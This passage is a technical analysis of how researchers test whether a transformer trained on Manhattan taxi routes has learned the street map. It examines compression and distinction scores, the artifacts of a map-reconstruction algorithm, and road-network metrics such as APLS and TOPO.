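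The random-walk model's distinction scores also have a weakness, because random pairs of states are easy to tell apart. Beckmann and colleagues found that the most common set of legal exits occurs at only 9.6% of intersections, so two random intersections have different legal next turns more than 90% of the time. The test rarely includes pairs with identical exits, like 5 and 6 in the small city, and only about one pair in 4,580 shares an intersection and differs only in destination.

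Vafa and colleagues also found that, in the shortest-path model, compression was worse at intersections with more two-way streets. They did not establish why.

### How much depends on the threshold

The threshold of 0.01 is a choice, so Vafa and colleagues repeated the tests with other thresholds on smaller samples, which is why the score at 0.01 differs slightly from the one above. The random-walk model's scores changed a great deal:

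| Threshold | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 (0.04) | 1.00 (0.00) | 1.00 (0.00) |
| 0.01 | 0.46 (0.06) | 1.00 (0.00) | 1.00 (0.00) |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 (0.05) | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.97 (0.02) |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 (0.01) | 0.99 (0.01) | 0.11 (0.03) |

At a threshold of one in a million, nearly every pair passes the compression test because almost any continuation, even one with an illegal turn, counts as permitted after both routes. The model therefore no longer rejects the continuations that separate different states, and distinction recall falls to 0.11. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model is incoherent at every threshold.

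That is true if coherence means a perfect score on every metric, but the scores at a threshold of 0.0001 are much better than those at 0.01, the threshold used for the main results. Compression rises to 0.79, and distinction barely falls. The results are also better when the permitted tokens are the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to more than 0.999. Compression is then 0.73, and both distinction scores are 1.00. So some of the failures at 0.01 are probably borderline cases. If a legal turn has a probability of 0.011 after one route and 0.009 after the other, the pair fails even though the model's predictions hardly differ. Borderline cases at 0.01 can't explain every failure, since about a fifth of pairs still fail at 0.0001.

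A third rule permits a fixed number of top-ranked tokens. With one, two and four tokens, the random-walk model's compression scores were 0.40, 0.21 and 0.64, and its distinction recall was 0.30, 0.73 and 0.51. This rule suits a street map badly. Some intersections have one exit and others have four, so any fixed number is too small for some or too large for others.

### One bad token fails a pair

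The length of the continuations matters as much as the threshold. When Vafa and colleagues compared continuations only one token long, the random-walk model's compression score was perfect, but with complete continuations it was 0.50. The model therefore permits the same next tokens after both routes at the point where they meet, and the continuations it permits differ only later.

A rough calculation shows how strict the full test is. Thirty continuations of 60 tokens contain 1,800 tokens, and all of them must clear the threshold. If each does so with probability 0.9995, independently of the others, the pair passes with probability

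0.9995¹⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.41.

A model that is consistent on all but one token in 2,000 would thus fail more than half of the pairs. Real inconsistencies tend to cluster, so the independence assumption is not strictly correct, but a score of 0.50 clearly doesn't mean the model's continuations differ half the time.

A model can do well on this test despite its strictness. Vafa and colleagues also applied it to the two Othello models from the earlier study of that game. The model trained on random legal games scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on distinction recall. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. An Othello game has up to 60 moves, so the first model must have kept its two sets of predictions consistent over many hundreds of sampled moves per board.

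The Othello test was easier in one respect, because its boards came from simulated random games, the same kind of game that the better model had trained on. In the taxi test, the destination is a random intersection anywhere in Manhattan, whereas the random-walk rides usually end close to where they begin, and this difference matters a great deal.

### The routes meet correctly, and the trouble comes later

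A pair of routes can fail the test even when the taxi's correct location can be read from the model's activations after both routes. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes in the random-walk model. At the end of each route, before any continuation, they read the taxi's location from the activations in layer 18 by finding the best match among the model's intersection features, which are directions in the activations that each stand for one intersection. Both routes gave the correct shared intersection in all 146 pairs, including the 94 that failed the test.

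This rules out the simple explanation, at least for these pairs. The model had the right location available after both routes, which fits its perfect score on one-token continuations. The result gives reason to look for the cause somewhere other than the meeting point, but it doesn't show that the model's internal state was the same after both routes. Two sets of activations can match the same intersection best and still differ in other ways.

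The failing pairs tended to have distant destinations. Of the 18 pairs with a destination up to 20 moves away, 72% passed, compared with 6% of the 34 pairs with a destination more than 60 moves away. The routes in these groups also differed in length, so Beckmann and colleagues ran a controlled version of the test. They fixed two 12-move routes to each of 60 intersections and changed only the destination token.

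| Moves to the destination | Median continuation, in moves | Illegal moves per 1,000 | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.983 |
| 5–11 | 43 | 0.10 | 1.000 |
| 12–20 | 62 | 0.11 | 0.933 |
| 21–30 | 72 | 0.27 | 0.817 |
| 31–45 | 83 | 1.18 | 0.700 |
| 46–60 | 86 | 4.45 | 0.400 |
| 61–99 | 85 | 9.18 | 0.167 |

Moving the destination lowered the score from 0.983 to 0.167, although both routes still gave the correct intersection in 419 of the 420 combinations of route pair and destination. Such a large drop suggests that a pair can fail even when the model can match up two routes to the same corner.

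The score falls partly because longer continuations offer more chances to disagree. But length can't explain the drop from 0.700 to 0.167 across the last three rows, where the typical continuation has 83 to 86 moves. The model must be making more errors per move. These rides are also unlike most of the rides it trained on. A taxi that has made 12 moves and has at least 61 to go must head fairly directly to its destination to arrive in under 100 moves, and random walks seldom do that.

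The second row, the most favorable to the model, covers the nine-move distance typical of random-walk rides. All 60 pairs passed, with about 1,300 sampled tokens per pair. The original test uses far more distant destinations. In the sample of 146 pairs, 83 had a destination more than 40 moves away. The headline score of 0.50 therefore averages results for nearby destinations, where the model is almost perfectly consistent, and distant ones, where it usually isn't.

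Across the seven rows, the compression score and the rate of illegal moves have a correlation of −0.957. Beckmann and colleagues say this supports their view that the compression test mostly detects the model losing track of the taxi later in the ride. A correlation over seven averages does not prove much by itself, because anything else that gets worse with distance would also correlate with the score.

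Their better evidence comes from an intervention. After every move, they added the true intersection's feature to the activations to give the model a stronger signal of the taxi's location. With the original test code, the compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691. Losing the location therefore causes some of the failures. It may not cause all of them, since the score stayed well below 1, though an imperfect edit would also leave some failures. A later section discusses why the location signal weakens on long rides.

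### Agreement on wrong answers

The compression test uses the street graph only to choose the two routes. It then compares the model's predictions after each route, without checking whether the continuations are legal. A pair can therefore pass even if the model permits the same illegal turn after both routes.

When Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller transformer on the random walks, it scored 0.404 on compression after 200 of 300,000 steps, not far below the original random-walk model's 0.50. Yet only 1.8% of its stress rides (rides generated between widely separated origins and destinations) stayed on the street graph, and reading its activations gave the right intersection about 3% of the time. By step 1,500 the compression score had fallen to 0.000, and it then climbed to 0.484 by the end of training. A model that knows almost nothing about the city can therefore score higher on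 compression than the same model after it has learned a good deal.

They warn that a compression score is meaningful only if the model also performs reasonably well on the task. The distinction test should catch many cases where a high compression score is misleading, as it does for the Connect-4 model that ignores the board, but they did not report distinction scores for this checkpoint. Comparing later models on compression alone is therefore risky. The implementation also matters. Teoh and colleagues report 0.65 for a small random-walk transformer trained with ordinary next-token prediction, while Beckmann and colleagues got 0.523 with the original code.

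For a model that already gives mostly legal directions, the compression test measures whether its predictions stay consistent from the point where two routes meet until the ride ends. A high score requires the model to have learned the streets, to track the taxi for dozens of further moves, and to keep the probabilities of legal turns above the threshold. A failure in any of these can produce a low score.

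Under Vafa and colleagues' formal definition, the cause makes no difference. A model that permits illegal turns has not recovered the map in its outputs, whatever its activations contain. For their analysis of this test, Beckmann and colleagues sampled 21,000 continuations using only tokens that the model gave a probability above 0.01, and about 28% left the street graph. But the compression score can't support the further conclusion that the model has no single representation of the corner where two routes meet. To investigate that, an evaluator should use short continuations and nearby destinations, and report distinction recall and legality alongside the score.

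## Drawing the map implied by the model's routes

A compression score doesn't show which streets a model has wrong. To see that, Vafa and colleagues had each model generate rides and then used an algorithm to draw the street map that the rides seemed to imply. The resulting maps have misdirected streets and flyovers (streets that pass over other streets), but some of what they show comes from the algorithm rather than from what the model has learned.

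### Why the rides don't determine a map

We can use the true street graph to locate the taxi only until it makes an illegal turn. Suppose a ride reaches intersection 5 and the model outputs North, but 5 has no street to the north. The street implied by this move might lead to 2, which lies directly north, run diagonally to 1 or 3, or end at an intersection that the real city doesn't have. The rest of the ride may favor one of these possibilities, but it rarely rules out all the others.

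If there are no limits on how the map is drawn, some map will fit any set of rides. For example, each ride could have its own road, with invented corners from origin to destination. That map would reproduce every ride but reveal nothing about the model. Another option is to keep the real corners but draw a separate map for each destination, since a model need not treat the streets the same way for every destination.

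Vafa and colleagues wanted a single map that people could read by eye, so they narrowed the problem with four constraints:

- The nodes are the 4,580 real intersections, drawn at their real latitudes and longitudes.
- At most one edge leaves an intersection in each of the eight directions.
- The number of edges leaving an intersection has a cap, either 4 or 8.
- The straight-line length of an edge has a cap, either half a mile or a mile.

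They also required that the algorithm, when it runs on legal rides alone, return a map consistent with the true one.

The rule of one edge per direction also holds in the real street graph, and it gives "go North from 5" a single meaning. A cap of 4 edges per intersection equals the maximum in the real graph. A cap of 8 has no effect, because there are only eight directions and each can have only one edge.

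The length cap has more influence on the drawing. Manhattan has roughly 23 square miles of land, so a circle with a half-mile radius should hold about 150 intersections, with fewer near the rivers. An illegal turn from the center could end at any of them. A circle with a one-mile radius holds up to four times as many.

Some sets of rides can't fit on any map that obeys these constraints. Vafa and colleagues give an example with two one-turn rides. Both start at v₁ and have the directions "East, end", but one finishes at v₂ and the other at v₃. A map would need two edges leaving v₁ to the East to fit both rides, and the constraints allow only one.

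In the small city, "1 2 E end" and "1 3 E end" are such a pair. The ride to 2 is legal, and the ride to 3 is wrong only because it stops a block early. A street map can't show a mistake about when to stop, so the algorithm counts the ride to 3 as a failure.

### The algorithm step by step

The algorithm starts with all the intersections and no streets, and takes the rides one at a time. It places the taxi at the ride's origin and reads the directions in order. For each direction, it does the following:

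1. If the map already has an edge with that label leaving the current intersection, it follows the edge.
2. Otherwise, it counts the edges that already leave the intersection. If the count has reached the cap, the ride fails and the algorithm moves on to the next one.
3. If there is room and the real city has a street in that direction, it adds the street to the map and follows it.
4. If the real city has no such street, it adds a false edge. It tries every intersection within the length cap as the far end, and picks the one from which it can follow the most later turns before the ride fails or needs another false edge.

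At the end token, the ride fails if the taxi isn't at its destination.

Vafa and colleagues say that this procedure gives the model the benefit of the doubt, and in one respect it does. The algorithm uses a real street whenever one has the right label, so a legal turn never creates an edge that isn't a real street.

However, one illegal turn is enough to add a false edge, and the algorithm never deletes it. The finished map shows an edge produced by a single ride the same way as a street used by thousands. The number of false edges therefore depends on how many rides are used to draw the map as well as on how often the model errs.

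False edges can also keep real streets off the map, because the algorithm checks for room before it looks for a real street. Suppose the small city had a cap of 2, the largest number of real exits at any intersection. If earlier rides had given intersection 2 the real street South and a false edge West, a later ride that legally went East from there would fail. This can't happen with a cap of 8.

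### A false edge that points the wrong way

For example, a ride from 2 to 4 has the directions "South, North, West, West". The first direction follows the real street from 2 to 5. No street leads North from 5, so the algorithm has to choose where a false edge from 5 ends. The remaining directions are West and West.

From 6, the ride can follow both remaining turns, first to 5 and then to 4. Intersections 1, 2, 3 and 4 have no street leading West, so they allow no further turns. The published pseudocode also lets a street loop back to the same intersection, but a loop at 5 would allow only one turn, West to 4, before the ride got stuck. The best choice is therefore 6, so the algorithm adds an edge from 5 to 6 labeled North. The ride reaches its destination, 4, and counts as a success.

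But 6 lies directly east of 5, so the new edge has an impossible orientation. Vafa and colleagues draw every edge so that it leaves its starting point in the direction of its label. If an edge is labeled South but ends to the north, they draw a line that starts southward and loops back. The edge from 5 to 6 would start northward and bend east. Their map of Manhattan has such streets, including one labeled Northwest that faces east.

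The algorithm requires the far end to be close enough and to let the ride continue, but it doesn't check whether the far end lies in the direction given by the label. If far ends were scattered at random around the starting corner, the label would be right about one time in eight.

The orientations still give some information about the model. If its only fault were treating one-way streets as two-way, the later turns would usually fit best from the neighboring corner in the direction of the label, and most false edges would look like ordinary streets. A drawing full of impossible orientations is therefore evidence against this being the model's only fault.

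A stricter algorithm could require each edge it adds to run in the direction of its label. North from 5 could then lead only to 2. The next turn, West, is illegal at 2, so it would need a second false edge, to 1. The ride would then fail at the last turn, also West, because there is no intersection west of 1. This rule would remove impossible orientations from the drawing, but only by counting rides like this one as failures.

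### A false edge that crosses another street

The ride "West, East, South, West, West" from 5 to 4 shows how flyovers arise. The first turn follows the real street from 5 to 4. The second turn, East, is illegal because the only street out of 4 leads North. South, West and West still remain. The table lists the possible far ends of the flyover, with neighboring intersections one unit apart.

| Far end | Distance from 4 | Later turns the algorithm can follow |
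|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.24 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 0 |

With a length cap of 2.5, the algorithm picks intersection 3. From there the ride goes South to 6, West to 5 and West to 4, where it ends correctly. The false edge from 4 to 3 is a flyover because it crosses the street from 2 to 5 halfway along, where there is no intersection. Its label is also slightly off, since 3 lies about 27 degrees north of east from 4, which rounds to Northeast because it is more than 22.5 degrees from east.

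In a dense street grid, almost any edge that skips an intersection will cross another street. Half a mile is about ten of Manhattan's short blocks, so even the tighter cap in the real maps allows many flyovers.

With a cap of 1.5, intersection 3 is out of range. The best remaining choice is intersection 2, from which the algorithm can go South to 5 and West to 4. The algorithm adds an edge from 4 to 2 and labels it East, although 2 lies to the northeast. This edge cuts diagonally through one block without crossing a street, so the map no longer has the flyover.

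The taxi is at 4 with one direction left, West, which is illegal there, so the algorithm has to add another false edge. Intersections 1, 2, 4 and 5 are all in range, and they tie because the ride has no later turns that could break the tie. The destination is 4, so the ride fails unless the algorithm happens to pick 4 itself, which would create a street that leaves 4 and comes straight back.

The model produced the same five directions in both cases. The drawing gains one false edge and the ride succeeds with the longer cap, but with the shorter cap it gains two and the ride probably fails. The cap even affects whether the last turn is legal, since the taxi can go west if the algorithm has placed it at 5 but not if it has placed it at 4.

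In general, only the first illegal turn in a ride is clearly the model's mistake. After that, the algorithm can only guess where the taxi is on the map, and therefore whether each later turn is legal. The number of false edges in a drawing may therefore differ from the number of mistakes the model made.

A ride can also fail even though some map would fit it. Even with the cap of 1.5, two other false edges would have worked, one from 4 to 5 labeled East and one from 5 to 6 labeled South. The ride would then go West to 4, East to 5, South to 6, West to 5 and West to 4, and end correctly. The edge from 4 to 5 would even look normal, because it would make a one-way street two-way.

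The algorithm misses this solution because it greedily takes the best-looking option at each step and never goes back. At that point, 5 looks useless as a far end because South is illegal there.

### Ties, ride order and failed rides

The pseudocode has no rule for ties, and ties should be common near the end of a ride. If the illegal turn is the last one, every intersection within the half-mile cap ties, which in Manhattan is about 150 candidates.

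A given direction is legal at about 27% of intersections. If legal directions were independent from one corner to the next, about 40 of the 150 candidates would allow one later turn, 11 would allow two, and three would allow three. Real streets are more regular than that, so these figures are only rough. They suggest that an illegal turn among the last three or four directions will often leave several far ends tied, and that the algorithm could usually find a far end that works for a few turns even if the model's later directions were random.

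The destination could break some ties, but the algorithm doesn't use it when it chooses a far end. For example, another ride from 2 to 4 goes "South, North, East, South, West". South takes the taxi to 5, where North is illegal. If the false edge goes to 1, the last three turns lead to 2, 5 and 4. If it goes to 2, they lead to 3, 6 and 5. Both far ends allow all three turns, but only 1 gets the taxi to its destination.

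The map also depends on the order in which the algorithm handles the rides. In the previous example, the ride "South, North, West, West" made North from 5 lead to 6. If the algorithm handles that ride first, the new ride also has to go North from 5 to 6. East is illegal at 6, so the map needs another false edge. If the new ride comes first, North from 5 leads to 1 or 2, and the other ride needs an extra edge. A simple check would be to draw the map several times, shuffling the rides each time, and see which false edges always lead to the same intersection.

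When a ride fails, the pseudocode doesn't remove the edges it added. The edge from 4 to 2 stays on the map even if the ride that produced it ends in the wrong place. Any later ride that goes East from 4 has to follow that edge to 2.

The pseudocode also stores only one label for each ordered pair of intersections. With a cap of 1.5, the ride "1 4 S S W end" makes an illegal turn at 1, and the best far end is 2. If the map already had the real street from 1 to 2, this ride would change its label from East to South. The next ride to go East from 1 would change it back. The map would no longer fit the ride that went South, although the algorithm had already counted that ride as a success.

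Vafa released the project's code on GitHub under the account name keyonvafa. The code has to handle ties in some way, and it may treat failed rides and repeated labels differently from the pseudocode, so anyone who wants to redraw the maps exactly should take these details from it.

### What a false edge says about the model

A false edge consists of a starting corner, a label and a far end. The model supplies the label, and at the first illegal turn of a ride the starting corner is the taxi's true position, so neither depends on the algorithm. The algorithm picks the far end, which depends on the later turns, the length cap, the other rides and sometimes how a tie is broken. The edge from 5 to 6 is therefore good evidence that the model output North at 5, but much weaker evidence that the model contains a street from 5 to 6.

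The algorithm also assumes that every illegal turn comes from an error in the model's street map. It moves the taxi along the map one edge at a time, so it must account for each illegal turn with a street, even if the model represented the streets correctly but misrepresented the taxi's position.

A model with a perfect map of the small city could produce the ride "South, North, East, South, West" through that kind of slip, if it mistakes 5 for 4 after the first turn. North is legal at 4 and leads to 1. From 1 the model goes East to 2, South to 5 and West to 4, and ends the ride. Every direction after the slip is correct for where the model places the taxi. The drawing still gains an edge from 5 to 1 or to 2, a street that exists in neither the model's map nor the city.

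Beckmann and colleagues raise this possibility as an objection to the drawn maps. The ride alone can't confirm it, because a model with a garbled street map could produce the same directions.

In principle, the turns after an error could help separate the two explanations. If the model's streets are right and it has misplaced the taxi once, a single jump to the mistaken position should explain the rest of the ride. If its streets are garbled, another error should soon follow. The algorithm's search for the longest continuation is close to a search for that jump.

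However, the length cap can keep the algorithm from drawing an edge to the right intersection. Beckmann and colleagues found that the random-walk model represents intersections with the same exits in similar ways, including some in different parts of the city. Confusing two of them could shift the taxi's tracked position by more than half a mile. The right intersection would then be out of range, and the algorithm would have to use a closer one that fits only the next few turns. After those turns it would need another false edge, and perhaps more, so a single error by a model with a sound map could add several impossible streets to the drawing.

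Vafa and colleagues report incoherent maps under every setting they tried, so the odd streets don't depend on one choice of caps. But the algorithm draws almost any illegal turn as an odd-looking street, so a messy map needs to be compared with maps the same algorithm draws from known kinds of errors. Vafa and colleagues made one such comparison, using legal rides they had corrupted at random.

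## Judging the drawn map against the real one

For each model, Vafa and colleagues drew their main maps from 6,400 rides. They picked each ride's origin and destination at random from all of Manhattan's intersections, skipped pairs that no legal route of fewer than 100 moves connects, and sampled one ride per pair from the model. They then put three maps side by side:

- one from only the valid rides, which make legal turns throughout and end at the destination
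- one from the same valid rides after they had relabeled a random turn in some of them
- one from all 6,400 rides.

In the close-up views, real streets are black and false edges are red. The map from valid rides can't contain red, because a legal turn never creates a false edge, so it only shows how much of the city the rides cover. The map from corrupted rides is much closer to the real city than the map from the random-walk model's full set of rides. In the random-walk model's map, red edges pass over other streets, and some leave a corner in one direction and bend round to an intersection that lies in another. Beckmann and colleagues compare this map to spaghetti, and Vafa and colleagues conclude that it "bears little resemblance to the actual streets of Manhattan".

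### Rides that fit no drawn map

The algorithm couldn't fit every ride onto its map. The table gives the number of failures out of 6,400 under each combination of the two caps.

| Most exits per intersection | Longest edge | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | half a mile | 1,513 | 2,213 | 1,987 |
| 8 | half a mile | 1,435 | 1,869 | 1,491 |
| 4 | one mile | 1,334 | 1,935 | 1,905 |
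| 8 | one mile | 1,174 | 1,702 | 1,323 |

The random-walk model did best on most of the earlier tests, but here it has more failures than the shortest-path model in every row. This is partly because a ride made entirely of legal turns still fails if it ends in the wrong place.

Beckmann and colleagues generated new stress rides with the random-walk model and counted illegal turns separately from wrong endings. Only 8.5% of the rides left the street graph, and 81% reached the destination, so at least 10.5% stayed on real streets but never arrived. The model imitates the wandering of its training rides, so it often runs out of moves before reaching a distant destination. The shortest-path and noisy-shortest-path models left the graph much more often, on 28.3% and 25.3% of rides.

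The exit cap matters most for the random-walk model. When edges can be half a mile long, raising the cap from 4 to 8 saves 496 of that model's rides, but only 78 of the shortest-path model's. These rides probably fail under the lower cap because false edges leave no room for real streets. Vafa and colleagues note that the random-walk maps have more edges because the rides are longer, which would make such crowding more common.

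Looser caps always reduce the number of failures here because they give the algorithm more freedom to add false edges, so a low failure count doesn't mean that the drawn map is accurate.

One of the published figures is also hard to reconcile with the pseudocode. With a cap of 8, a valid ride can't fail, because the algorithm always has room for a real street. Vafa and colleagues report that 20% of the random-walk model's rides were invalid, or 1,280 of 6,400, so no more than 1,280 should have failed. But 1,491 and 1,323 failed in the two settings with a cap of 8. The 20% may be a rough figure, or the code may differ from the pseudocode.

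### What the corruption control rules out

The map from corrupted rides is a control. A model might represent the streets perfectly but occasionally output the wrong direction, and Vafa and colleagues tested whether such errors could produce the messy map. They corrupted 20% of the valid rides for the random-walk model, 25% for the shortest-path model and 35% for the noisy-shortest-path model, to match the share of each model's rides that were invalid. The control map looked much better than the model's, so they concluded that the model was not simply making transcription errors.

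In the small city, the legal ride "East, South, West, West" takes a taxi from 2 to 4 by way of 3, 6 and 5. If the control relabels South as North, the ride becomes "East, North, West, West". No street leads North from 3, so the algorithm has to add a false edge labeled North. It draws the edge from 3 to 6, where the original ride went, because both remaining turns can be followed from there. The label is the opposite of the true direction, but 3 and 6 are neighbors on the real map.

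Most corruptions should end like this. Changing one label leaves the rest of the ride legal from the true next intersection, which is nearly always within range. Exceptions can occur near the end of a ride, where several far ends may tie, or when the new label happens to be another legal turn. If the new label comes at random from the other seven directions, it will be legal about one time in six, since an average intersection has 1.15 other exits (1.15/7).

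The control therefore produces plenty of impossible orientations. If the wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other seven directions, it will be off by about 103 degrees on average, compared with 90 degrees if the far end lay in a random direction. But the control rarely produces long edges. Its false edges usually span a single block, whereas the model's can reach half a mile and cross many streets, so flyovers are better evidence against simple transcription errors than impossible orientations are.

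Isolated transcription errors are a poor explanation for the model's illegal turns. The control map looks cleaner than the one drawn from the model's rides, even though more of the control's rides have a wrong turn. The control corrupts a fifth of about 5,100 valid rides, or roughly 1,000. If the model's original rides left the graph as often as those in the re-run, only about 540 of the 6,400 contained an illegal turn. Beckmann and colleagues also found that only 6% of illegal moves were unlucky draws, in which the model gave illegal moves a total probability below 0.001 but the sampling picked one anyway.

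However, the algorithm may also make the control look better than it should, because later rides can overwrite labels. If a later ride legally goes South from 3, the label of the edge from 3 to 6 changes back to South, and the false edge disappears. A flyover has no real street between its two ends, so no legal turn can erase it. If the published code works this way, later rides will remove many of the false edges from the control map but leave most of the model's long ones.

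More importantly, the control tests only one kind of error. After a relabeled turn, the ride continues from the right place. But if a model with a good map loses track of where the taxi is, its next directions fit a different intersection, so a single mistake can produce one or more long false edges.

This objection comes from analyzing the algorithm. Vafa and colleagues showed that a good map with occasional transcription errors would give a cleaner drawing, but they did not test a good map with occasional errors about where the taxi is.

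### Longer trips than in training

The maps also depend on which trips the model has to make. Beckmann and colleagues found that the origins and destinations of the rides used to draw the maps are a median of 32 moves apart, compared with nine in the random-walk training data. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that these pairs differ from those in training, and report that the share of valid rides falls from over 95% to between 65% and 80%, depending on the model.

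Distance is a plausible cause of the drop in valid rides for the random-walk model, since its compression score also fell when the destination was far away. The shortest-path model trained on rides with about 38 directions on average, so a trip of 32 moves is not unusual for it, yet its share of valid rides still falls to about 75%. A more likely explanation for that drop is that real taxi trips cluster in busy areas, while the random pairs cover all intersections equally.

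To check whether the unfamiliar trips were to blame, Vafa and colleagues drew another set of maps from 50,000 rides per model, choosing start and end points the same way as in training. More than 95% of these rides were valid, but the maps still contained false edges that they describe as incoherent, so unfamiliar trips can't be the whole explanation.

But these maps use nearly eight times as many rides as the main ones, so the two sets are hard to compare by eye. If 1% of the 50,000 rides contained an illegal turn, that would be 500 rides, close to the estimate of 540 for the random-walk model's main map. Two maps could therefore look equally messy even if 1% of rides had errors in one and 8.5% in the other.

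### Why rare errors leave lasting edges

Two rides from the previous section show how much the drawing can exaggerate a model's error rate. One goes "South, North, West, West" from 2 to 4, and the other goes "West, East, South, West, West" from 5 to 4. With a length cap of 2.5, they produce this map:

| Edge | Label | In the real city? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | South | yes |
| 5 to 6 | North | no |
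| 6 to 5 | West | yes |
| 5 to 4 | West | yes |
| 4 to 3 | East | no |
| 3 to 6 | South | yes |

Two of the nine turns are illegal, and two of the drawn map's six edges are false. The other four edges match four of the city's seven real streets.

Now suppose the model makes 100 more rides, all from 4 to 5 by the legal route "North, East, East, South, West". They add 500 legal turns, so only two of 509 turns are illegal, or 0.4%. The rides also add the three missing streets to the map, but two of its nine edges are still false, or 22%. More legal rides would further lower the share of illegal turns but not the share of false edges, because all the real streets are already on the map.

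The same thing happens in Manhattan. Legal turns can add at most 9,846 streets, and most of them just repeat streets that the map already has. The city's 4,580 intersections and eight directions make 36,640 combinations, so there are 26,794 places where an illegal turn could add a false edge. If a particular illegal turn occurs on a share λ of rides, the probability that it has occurred at least once after n rides is

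1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

An error that occurs once in 10,000 rides has about a 47% chance of appearing at least once in 6,400 rides and more than a 99% chance in 50,000. The map would be less misleading if the width of each edge showed how many rides used it, or if it left out edges that only one or two rides support. An evaluator should at least use the same number of rides for every map.

Ride validity also affects comparisons between models. Teoh and colleagues ran the same algorithm on four transformers and judged the resulting maps by eye. They describe the false edges of the model trained with their own method as "sparse and mostly local". But only 1.3% of that model's rides between unfamiliar pairs were invalid, compared with 3.0% for the ordinary next-token model. If both maps used the same number of rides, the cleaner map may look better mainly because fewer than half as many of its rides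 were invalid. A visual comparison can't show whether the remaining errors are also less strange.

### Measuring the difference

Vafa and colleagues gave no numerical score for how closely a drawn map matches the real one. Engineers who extract road maps from satellite images have developed several such scores. Their problem is harder, because the intersections in an extracted map rarely line up exactly with the real ones. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Road Network Reconstructions* (Citraro, Koziński and Fua, 2019) points out that comparing two such graphs exactly is a matching problem with no efficient algorithm. In the Manhattan maps, the intersections are already the same, so the edges can be compared directly.

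The simplest scores are edge precision and edge recall. Precision is the share of drawn edges that are real, and recall is the share of real streets that appear on the drawn map. In the small city, the two example rides give a precision of 4/6, or 0.67, and a recall of 4/7, or 0.57. Low recall may only mean that the rides didn't cover the whole city, so a useful comparison is the recall of the map drawn from valid rides.

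Precision counts all false edges equally, but some are less plausible than others. An evaluator can measure the angle between an edge's labeled direction and its actual direction. For a real street, this angle should be at most 22.5 degrees, because the labels divide the compass into eight equal parts. The false edge from 5 to 6 is labeled North but runs east, so it is off by 90 degrees. The false edge from 4 to 3 is off by 27 degrees.

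Another measure is the number of flyovers, places where a false edge crosses another edge away from an intersection. The small map has one, on the edge from 4 to 3. Manhattan has real underpasses and ramps, so the count for the true street graph won't be zero and should serve as the baseline.

None of these scores measures how useful the map would be for finding a route. Van Etten, Lindenbaum and Bacastow (2018), in *SpaceNet*, proposed a score for this purpose called Average Path Length Similarity, or APLS. It compares the shortest route between two points on the real map with the shortest route between the same points on the drawn map. If L(a, b) is the real length and L′(a, b) the drawn length, the score is

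APLS = 1 − (1/N) Σ min{1, |L(a, b) − L′(a, b)| / L(a, b)},

where the sum covers all N pairs that have a route on the real map. A pair with no route on the drawn map adds the maximum error of 1. The final score runs from 0 to 1, and identical maps score 1.

On the map from the two example rides, the route from 5 to 6 has length 1, because the false edge leads straight there. The real route goes around the city and has length 5, so this pair adds an error of 4/5. Fourteen of the 30 pairs have no route, mostly because no drawn edge leads to or from 1. The map's score is 0.43, and it rises to 0.95 once the 100 legal rides have filled in the missing streets, even though both false edges are still there.

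APLS is therefore much more sensitive to missing streets than to a few false ones. It also ignores labels. The edge from 3 to 6 that the corruption control labeled North has the same length as the real street, so a map with that error and no others would score a perfect 1. The control map would probably score very high for this reason, and a map with many flyovers would probably score lower because flyovers create shortcuts.

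The comparison can also run in the other direction, by looking for the drawn map's routes on the real one. The map from the two example rides then scores 0.81, because most of its routes are about the right length. *GLD-Road* (2025), a study of road extraction from satellite images, combines the scores from the two directions by dividing their product by their sum. Identical maps would then score only 0.5, so it makes sense to double the result, which gives the small map 0.56.

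Another common score, TOPO, compares the maps locally. It starts at the same place on both maps, follows the roads for a fixed distance, and checks whether they lead to the same places. *City-Scale Road Extraction from Satellite Imagery v2* (2019) reports both TOPO and APLS, sampling at most 500 points for APLS to keep the work manageable on large maps.

A simplified version of TOPO for the small city lists the intersections within two units of each starting corner. The real map has 15 such connections and the map from the two rides has nine, of which eight are correct, for a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.53. The flyover from 4 to 3 doesn't count against the map because it is 2.24 units long, which puts its far end out of range. The original TOPO score reduces this problem by placing checkpoints along the roads, but it still covers only the area around each starting point. Van Etten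 and colleagues put that area at about 300 meters, while a false edge in the Manhattan maps can be 800 meters long.

In road-map research, Citraro and colleagues tested which errors each type of score can detect. They added known errors, such as gaps, doubled roads and random extra connections, to real road networks and checked how the scores changed. They found that every existing type of score missed some kinds of error. TOPO, for instance, starts only from points on the true map, so it can miss false roads far from any real one.

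For the Manhattan maps, edge precision and recall should be reported first, along with the number of rides. The angles and crossings would test the claims about impossible orientations and flyovers, and APLS would measure how much the errors affect route finding. All of these depend to some extent on how the algorithm chooses the far ends of edges. An evaluator could avoid this by stopping each ride at its first illegal turn and recording the intersection, the direction and how often the turn occurs.

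### A wrong map or a lost taxi

Better scores would measure how far a drawn map is from the real one, but they wouldn't explain the difference. Looking at where and when the illegal turns happen is more helpful for that. If a model has learned a nonexistent street leading North from intersection 5, it should allow that turn on the fifth move of a ride as well as on the eightieth. If it has learned the right streets but sometimes loses track of the taxi's position, its errors should instead cluster where the position is hard to track.

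Beckmann and colleagues found that the random-walk model's illegal turns, which take the taxi off the street graph, were strongly clustered. Situations in which the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go made up 5.4% of all situations in the stress rides but produced 57.4% of the illegal turns. These figures imply that an illegal turn was about 24 times as likely there as elsewhere. Such situations made up only 0.1% of those in ordinary held-out rides.

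This is good evidence against the idea that the model has a single map with fixed mistakes. It is weaker evidence that the model has a correct map, because a model with no map, which had only learned which turns tend to follow which, would also do worst in situations that its training data rarely covered.

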